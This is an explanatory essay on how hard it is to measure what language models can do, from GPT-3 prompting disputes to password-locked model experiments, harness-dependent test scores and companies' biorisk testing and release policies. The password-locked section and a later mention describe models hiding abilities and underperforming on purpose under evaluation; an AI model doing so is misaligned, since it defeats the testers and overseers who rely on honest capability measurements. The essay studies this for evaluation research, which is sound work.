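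In November 2021, nostalgebraist added a note to the essay correcting its claim that nobody knew how able GPT-3 was. A method called P-tuning, published that March, trains a set of numbers that take the place of a written prompt. It made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests that includes Word in Context. Nostalgebraist knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3, so the question about GPT-3 itself was still open.

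### Hiding an ability on purpose

When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the model had the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by training models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. For programming, the strong answers came from a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model, and the weak ones imitated Pythia-1B, which has about a billion. The researchers could use the password to see what a locked model could do, then try to elicit that ability without it.

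First they fine-tuned the locked models on good solutions to some problems and tested them on others:

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Solutions needed to recover most of the hidden ability | Final score compared with the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Often just one | About as good |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12,500 | Often just one | About as good |
| Explaining bugs in programs | 3,726 | Very few | Clearly worse |
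| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | A few hundred | About as good |

Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions took longer because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. Training on one subject often unlocked others. In a model with both mathematics and programming locked, training on solutions to one helped unlock the other, even when the two had different passwords.

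The method fell short in several situations:

- The solutions were poor. When Llama-7B, a weaker model, wrote them, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its own hidden ability, however many solutions it saw.
- The model couldn't imitate the solutions well. This probably explains the gap on explaining bugs, because training on the strong model's own explanations closed it.
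- The solutions came from a subject that the researchers hadn't locked. These did little to unlock the ones they had.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good solution but software can recognise one. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on the best 64 answers and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability at programming and at explaining bugs. It worked much less well on mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which gave few right answers to reward. A model locked to produce random tokens never improved.

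These experiments give testers an estimate of q, which they otherwise lack. If a method finds nine out of ten hidden abilities, its failure on a new model lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 9%. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this might be too optimistic, because they had specifically trained in the abilities that they then hid, which may have made them unusually easy to bring back. The weak answers were also attempts to imitate the strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point. In a toy experiment with small models that were locked from the beginning of their training, unlocking still worked but took two to four times as much data.

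They also think their results weaken Anthropic's evaluation of its Claude 3 model for dangerous abilities, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on solutions from an earlier Claude. If those solutions were too weak, this would be like trying to unlock a model by training it on Llama-7B's answers. A model could also underperform on purpose, and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained to keep withholding hard vulnerabilities even under elicitation.

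### The tests of 2026

Models have improved enormously since GPT-3, but their scores still depend on how people test them. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar game-like environments, whose rules the model has to work out by acting in them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the test's makers published two scores, which appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

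| Software around the model | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Adapted, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The better score also cost less. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the software around a model, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers. Both runs used the same weights. OpenAI had earlier investigated why another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was struggling to learn over time on the same test. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the problem partly to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the conversation.

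This is a larger version of a problem from 2020, when AI Dungeon gave GPT-3 only about the last thousand tokens of a game. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize measured and published both. The Next Web's headline goes too far if it means that the harness, rather than the model, deserves credit for the higher score, because preserving a model's own reasoning doesn't give it the rules of a game. The standard score is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but it would be poor evidence that GPT-6 Astra couldn't do the remaining 37%.

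Sometimes a model's answer is marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. With web search, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

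As models improve, a larger share of their apparent failures will be errors in the answer key. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. When a model that is right half the time disagrees with the key, the model is right in only about 5% of cases. For a model that is right 98% of the time, that figure rises to about 71%.

Even Astra's one remaining failure is questionable. No model solved the problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues admit that their solution relies on some wordplay on the question's terms.

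Their other results show that giving a model more help can also cause failures. GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web search and only 21 with it, largely because of an early sign error that spread through a set of linked problems. Claude Opus 5.5 solved one problem without web search, but with web search it kept hitting its output limit and so gave no valid answer. Without web search, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. Each model had only one run under each condition, so some of these differences are probably luck. Testers shouldn't assume that the setup with the most tools will show what a model can do.

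### When a failure is an attempt

All this assumes that people know what it means for a model to have an ability. On the simplest definition, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. This is close to Gwern's "whether any prompt works", except that it excludes lucky successes. Greenblatt and colleagues add that the prompt must not supply the ability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a translation test.

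Philosophers have debated a different view of human ability for over a century: you can do something if you would succeed if you tried. Some philosophers have adapted this view to language models without assuming that models literally try. They count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation for it is that the model was aiming at the task. On their account, the model has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed under some conditions.

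One way to recognise an attempt is to change the question and compare the answers. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to everything would fail the first check, even though 57 is the right answer to the original sum.

Testers can sort failures by whether the model attempted the task. If GPT-3 answers a question about a horse's eyes with a knock-knock joke, it hasn't attempted the question, so the joke is little evidence of whether it knows the answer. When it added 455 and 38 and got 483, it failed to carry but was evidently adding, so that failure does count against its arithmetic. In the parity test, the best-known negative result about GPT-3, it mostly copied the previous line. Most of those answers weren't attempts by this standard, so the result is weaker evidence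 about parity than the evenly split probabilities seem to suggest.

By this definition, a model that never attempts a task under any conditions might seem able to do it, because it has no failed attempts. One fix is to require that the model have a reasonable chance of attempting the task. Enthusiasts could also use the definition to excuse failures, by deciding after each wrong answer that the model wasn't trying. Testers can prevent this by choosing the rule for recognising attempts before they see any results.

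### Whether anything could refute the claim

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and he pointed out that a bare claim that something exists somewhere is not. "GPT-3 can do this, given the right prompt" seems to be a claim of this kind. If a thousand prompts fail, a believer can always say that the right one has yet to be found. Marcus and Davis make much the same complaint in their joke about the child looking for a pony in the manure.

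The complaint applies to people who go from "you haven't shown that GPT-3 can't" to "GPT-3 probably can", but not really to the sampling claim, which is a point of logic about what failed prompts can prove. Saying that GPT-3 probably can do something needs its own evidence, such as a record of how often apparent failures turn out to be the tester's fault. Gwern said he had such a record, and this part of his case was testable. Someone could have picked fifty published failures at random, given a prompt programmer a day to work on each, and scored the resulting prompts on new questions. If only five had been fixable, Gwern's "overwhelming majority" would have been wrong. He also risked being wrong in the other direction by claiming that no prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, which a single good prompt would have disproved.

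Researchers still had no general solution several years later. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as open questions how to prove that a model lacks an ability without testing every possible input, and how to tell a missing ability from one the tester failed to bring out.

The best reply to the charge that failure can never count against an ability is to attach limits to the claim. Anyone who says a model has an ability should state how many prompts people may try, how many samples they may draw, which tools the model may use and how much fine-tuning they may do. "GPT-3 can compare word senses" is hard to refute, but it becomes easy to refute when restated as "With a two-step prompt written by hand, and no fine-tuning, GPT-3 gets at least 65% of new Word in Context questions right." A score of 55% on 638 questions would be about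 five standard errors below 65%.

People can still argue over which budget to use. A company that wants a reassuring result can choose a small one, and so can a critic who wants a failure. But a budget makes the disagreement specific. It also replaces a yes-or-no question with a more useful one about how much effort an ability takes to bring out. An ability that appears after one solved example takes much less effort than one that needs several hundred.

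Some of the negative results about GPT-3 hold up well when stated this way. The claim that GPT-3 can't do parity was too broad, given the results people got with written steps. The narrower claim that GPT-3 doesn't pick up parity from the solved examples that fit in a prompt when it has to answer immediately is consistent with everything people found.

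## What undiscovered abilities mean for releasing a model

A company can't control how hard users will look for a model's abilities. OpenAI's staff tried a few prompts per task on GPT-3, and then thousands of other people tried whatever occurred to them. Some people who expect this to happen again conclude that companies should release models more slowly, because they don't fully know what they are releasing. Others conclude that companies should let outsiders test models sooner and more freely, because outsiders often find abilities that the makers missed.

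### A release that OpenAI could reverse

OpenAI gave three reasons in 2020 for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing it. First, customers' payments would support its research. Second, the model was so large that only big companies could have run their own copy. Third, OpenAI found it hard to predict how people would use the model, so it wanted to be able to restrict or end their access if they used it harmfully. Publishing the weights would have removed that option, because OpenAI could not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded.

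The third reason makes sense even for a company that knows little about its model's abilities, as long as it notices when something goes wrong. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, asking among other things how open-ended it was. It thought people could most easily misuse applications that produced large amounts of text from any prompt. AI Dungeon fit that description, and its players discovered that GPT-3 could work in steps. A stricter company might have rejected the game, which would probably have delayed the discovery.

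OpenAI found misuse of GPT-3 that it hadn't expected. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company first set up its monitoring to catch the dangers its researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content. OpenAI later stopped hundreds of people and groups who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's output for fear of long misleading articles, but a pilot study suggested that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

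These were mostly unexpected uses of abilities that GPT-3 was known to have, such as writing advertisements. Still, they show that a company can misjudge its model's risks even after studying them for years, and that it may discover the mistake only by letting people use the model.

### What the AI Dungeon restrictions cost

In 2021, OpenAI used its power to change the terms after release. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some AI Dungeon players were getting the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude, the company behind the game, to act immediately. Latitude gives a slightly different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, writing that it learned players were publishing such stories and then raised the subject with OpenAI.

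Latitude agreed with the ban but handled it badly, as it later admitted. It hurriedly wrote its own filters instead of using OpenAI's, which blocked even the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning. The software also banned some players by mistake, and Latitude's staff read private stories until August 2021. Some of the offending text wasn't the players' fault, because unsafe material had got into both Latitude's fine-tuning data and OpenAI's training data.

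The filters also made the game less useful for testing GPT-3. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes an August update in which Latitude announced that its own models would answer when a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter. Someone testing GPT-3 could therefore be reading another model's answer. Latitude had caused the same confusion in 2020 by having GPT-2 write the first reply. The new filters probably don't explain the sharp drop in quality that Gwern noticed, because he dates it to March 2021, before Latitude switched them on.

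The episode was only partly a success for OpenAI's approach. OpenAI could force a change quickly once it decided to, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights. But players had been warning publicly since the game's first months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and OpenAI had exempted Latitude from the filters it required of most customers. GPT-3 had been running in the game since July 2020. Players therefore knew about the problem long before OpenAI acted, much as they knew about step-by-step prompting before academics measured it.

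### The case for going slowly

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, argue that companies can predict a larger model's overall accuracy at guessing the next token but not which abilities it will have. One of their examples is GPT-3's arithmetic. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter version about 8%, and the full model about 80%. Someone who had tested only the smaller versions would have had little reason to expect the full model's accuracy.

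In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue for regulation partly because dangerous abilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them, both during development and after release. They call this the unexpected capabilities problem. Their other two reasons are that companies struggle to prevent misuse of a released model and that models can spread quickly to other people. They recommend that companies assess the risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, and reassess it when new information arrives.

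Both papers advise caution about release, but neither presents secrecy as the solution. Part of Ganguli and colleagues' case for caution is that more people should examine models. They want to give academics more computing power and improve the methods for deliberately searching models for harmful behaviour.

Neither paper gives a company a number for how much a finished model might still improve. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to supply one in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*. They reviewed methods that people apply after the original training: tools, prompts, software that organises a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. These methods help with different tasks, so the researchers converted the gains into a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain:

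compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the amount needed to train a model that does equally well unaided. If a better prompt makes a model perform like one trained with ten times the computing power, the gain is 10.

Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. They were also cheap, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on published results, which probably favour methods that worked. And a method with a gain of 20 on mathematics may do nothing for biology. Even so, the gains are too large to ignore, and they fit Gwern's guess that a model might need to be more than ten times larger to do as well without writing out its steps.

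Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests should give a warning while a model was still about six times too small to be dangerous. A new prompting method with a gain of 5 would use up nearly all of this buffer, leaving a factor of 1.2. Two such methods with independent effects would have a combined gain of 25, far more than the buffer. Their effects might well overlap in practice, since a prompt and a fine-tuning run can fix the same weakness, but a company can't assume they will.

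### The case for letting people in

The prompt programmers' discoveries are the most obvious evidence for giving more people access to a model. OpenAI chose to give Gwern API access, but the AI Dungeon players had no direct connection with the company. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-3 until it understood the model, it would have had to make these discoveries without their help.

Numbers are a large part of the advantage. Suppose that each person who uses a model has a one in a thousand chance of stumbling on a particular ability. If N people use it independently, the chance that somebody finds the ability is

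1 − 0.999ᴺ

A team of 20 testers has about a 2% chance of finding the ability. Among 20,000 people, roughly the number OpenAI said played AI Dungeon each day, someone is almost certain to find it. Colleagues also tend to share ideas about what to try, so their attempts aren't independent, and this lowers a small team's chance further.

The same arithmetic is a reason for caution if the ability is dangerous. If one user in a thousand means harm, 20,000 players include about 20 such people, and one of them may find the ability before a well-meaning player does. Wide access is therefore a risky way to discover that a model can help make a weapon, even though it works very well for discovering harmless abilities such as addition.

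Giving researchers access to a model also exposes its faults. Marcus and Davis repeatedly asked OpenAI for research access in 2020, but the company put them off indefinitely while giving access to many journalists. They called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. They had to rely on Summers-Stay's access, which limited how much they could test, and they warned that GPT-3 might have worse problems they had no chance to find.

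The refusal seems to have reduced the quality of Marcus and Davis's criticism as well as its extent. With API access, they could have tested every question on GPT-3 itself, without first screening them in AI Dungeon. OpenAI had some excuse, because its academic programme was flooded with applications and gave priority to research on fairness and representation. But a company that chooses who tests its model will always be open to the suspicion that it has left out the harshest critics.

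Outsiders may be losing some of their advantage. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic graded its own result, however. The task also had a clear target, whereas nobody playing AI Dungeon in July 2020 had set out to discover step-by-step prompting.

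### Two versions of one model

Some companies now try to combine caution with access by giving different people different versions of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

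This has some of the same drawbacks as the AI Dungeon filters. When Anthropic released the first Fable in June 2026, it warned that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, and it had a weaker model answer the flagged ones (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). By August, it had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false alarms but still barred work in virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A member of the public who tests Fable on virology will therefore underestimate the model, and a prompt programmer would need Anthropic's approval to find out what it really knows.

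The arrangement does let a company act later, which OpenAI wanted in 2020. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. No company could have blocked people who were running published weights on their own computers.

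### How hard companies look before they rule an ability out

A company can hold back a dangerous ability only if it knows the model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 commits the company to estimating what the attackers it worries about could get a model to do. Testers are supposed to use the highest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons. This is close to what Gwern asked of critics, and much more than OpenAI did when it tested GPT-3's arithmetic.

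In guidelines published in 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, asked testers to read the failures and separate real ones from "spurious" ones, which somebody could probably fix with a little work, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models whenever their effective computing power (the amount used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also planned early-warning tests that would leave a buffer between one round and the next.

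Such rules are hard to keep. Anthropic acknowledged in an October 2024 review that some of its tests for dangerous abilities had left out basic techniques, such as drawing several answers or letting the model write out its reasoning (the review is included in a history of its safety policy, Anthropic 2026). AI Dungeon players had discovered the second technique four years earlier. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but it started keeping track of such gaps.

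In the same review, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict a buffer. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted more time for elicitation. Anthropic responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. The longer interval makes sense if rushed tests miss a lot, but it also gives users twice as long to discover an ability before the next round.

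The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on judgement. Its main sections set no minimum amount of elicitation and no numerical margin for later improvements. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It promises to report on the risks of its released models every three to six months, and to publish a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

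That schedule is reasonable for catching new models but less suited to catching new prompts for old ones, because the rules for these reports don't specifically require anyone to retest a released model when somebody invents a better way to use it. A company could meet every deadline and still miss a 2026 discovery comparable to step-by-step prompting.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025 while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Adding protections despite that uncertainty is probably the best response to a test that can't rule an ability out, though a company can only do it when the protections are ready and not too burdensome.

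### What 153 novices could do

Most tests ask a model questions, but people who worry about biological weapons want to know what a person could do with its help. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks resembled steps in producing a virus.

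Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

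This trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but it was too small to rule out that they helped. Only four people in one group and five in the other completed the core set, so the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points either way. Even if AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to around 12%, a trial of this size might easily have failed to detect it.

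The novices also chose their own prompts, which is realistic because a person trying to misuse a model would have to do the same. But one good prompt posted on a forum can help everyone who reads it. The trial measured what novices got from the models that summer, with the prompting skills they had then. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, companies had released better models, and people had had another six months to learn to use the old ones.

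Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 were reasonable given what the company knew, though they may look excessive in hindsight because the model belongs to the generation that was current during the trial. Anthropic had to decide before anyone had run the trial, and even now the result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain known weapons and use them. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having crossed it. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people who could do the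 job.

Anthropic has been finding it harder to rule out that its models have crossed the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026, it considered the judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In September, it again decided that a new version, Mythos 5.1, hadn't crossed the threshold, but with some uncertainty.

An outside assessment of that decision, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), agreed with the conclusion but found weaknesses in the testing. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, and only three assessed the help the model gave with chemical weapons. On one automated task, designing RNA sequences, Mythos could use only a million tokens, which cost about $50. The human participants had two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the reviewers' estimate of $150 to $250 an hour for a scientist's time. The reviewers suspected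 that a larger token allowance would have raised the model's score. They also objected that no outside group had tested the model's biological abilities before release, although METR had tested its ability to work autonomously.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again concluded that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. In one exercise, 32 participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scientific problem about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Afterwards, 27 of them believed they couldn't have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

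Those figures suggest that the model is a very useful assistant, but Anthropic is reassured by weaknesses in the work. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos often cited research that was only superficially relevant or overestimated how original an idea was. To cross CB-2, a model would have to replace a specialist's judgement, so these failures do count as evidence that Mythos lacks the ability.

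The poor results are weaker evidence of what the model can do than they would be if it had been working under good conditions. The teams also had significant practical problems, which Anthropic thought might be due to the software and tools around the model. As with the tests of GPT-3 in AI Dungeon, it is hard to tell how much of the poor result came from the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos 5.2, but Mowshowitz discusses its tests under alignment, not biology.

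Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of such documents, agreed that Mythos 5.2 probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but wanted Anthropic to specify what result would have changed its conclusion. Mowshowitz also doubted that this way of testing would give warning of a sudden improvement, which might happen if someone found a way around the models' usual failures.

The doubt is well founded. Designing a weapon takes many steps, so, as in Gwern's toy model, a model may score poorly on feasibility until its judgement is nearly good enough, then improve very quickly. A new prompting technique, such as asking the model to check whether its ideas are new, could produce the same jump without any change to the model. The tests of Mythos 5.2 are therefore decent evidence about the model as people used it in November 2026, but much weaker evidence about what they might do with it a year later.

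Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November, three weeks after the release, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause gives the company's own testers more time, but they will have less help from the public in finding what they have missed unless Anthropic also lets more outsiders test the models it is holding back.
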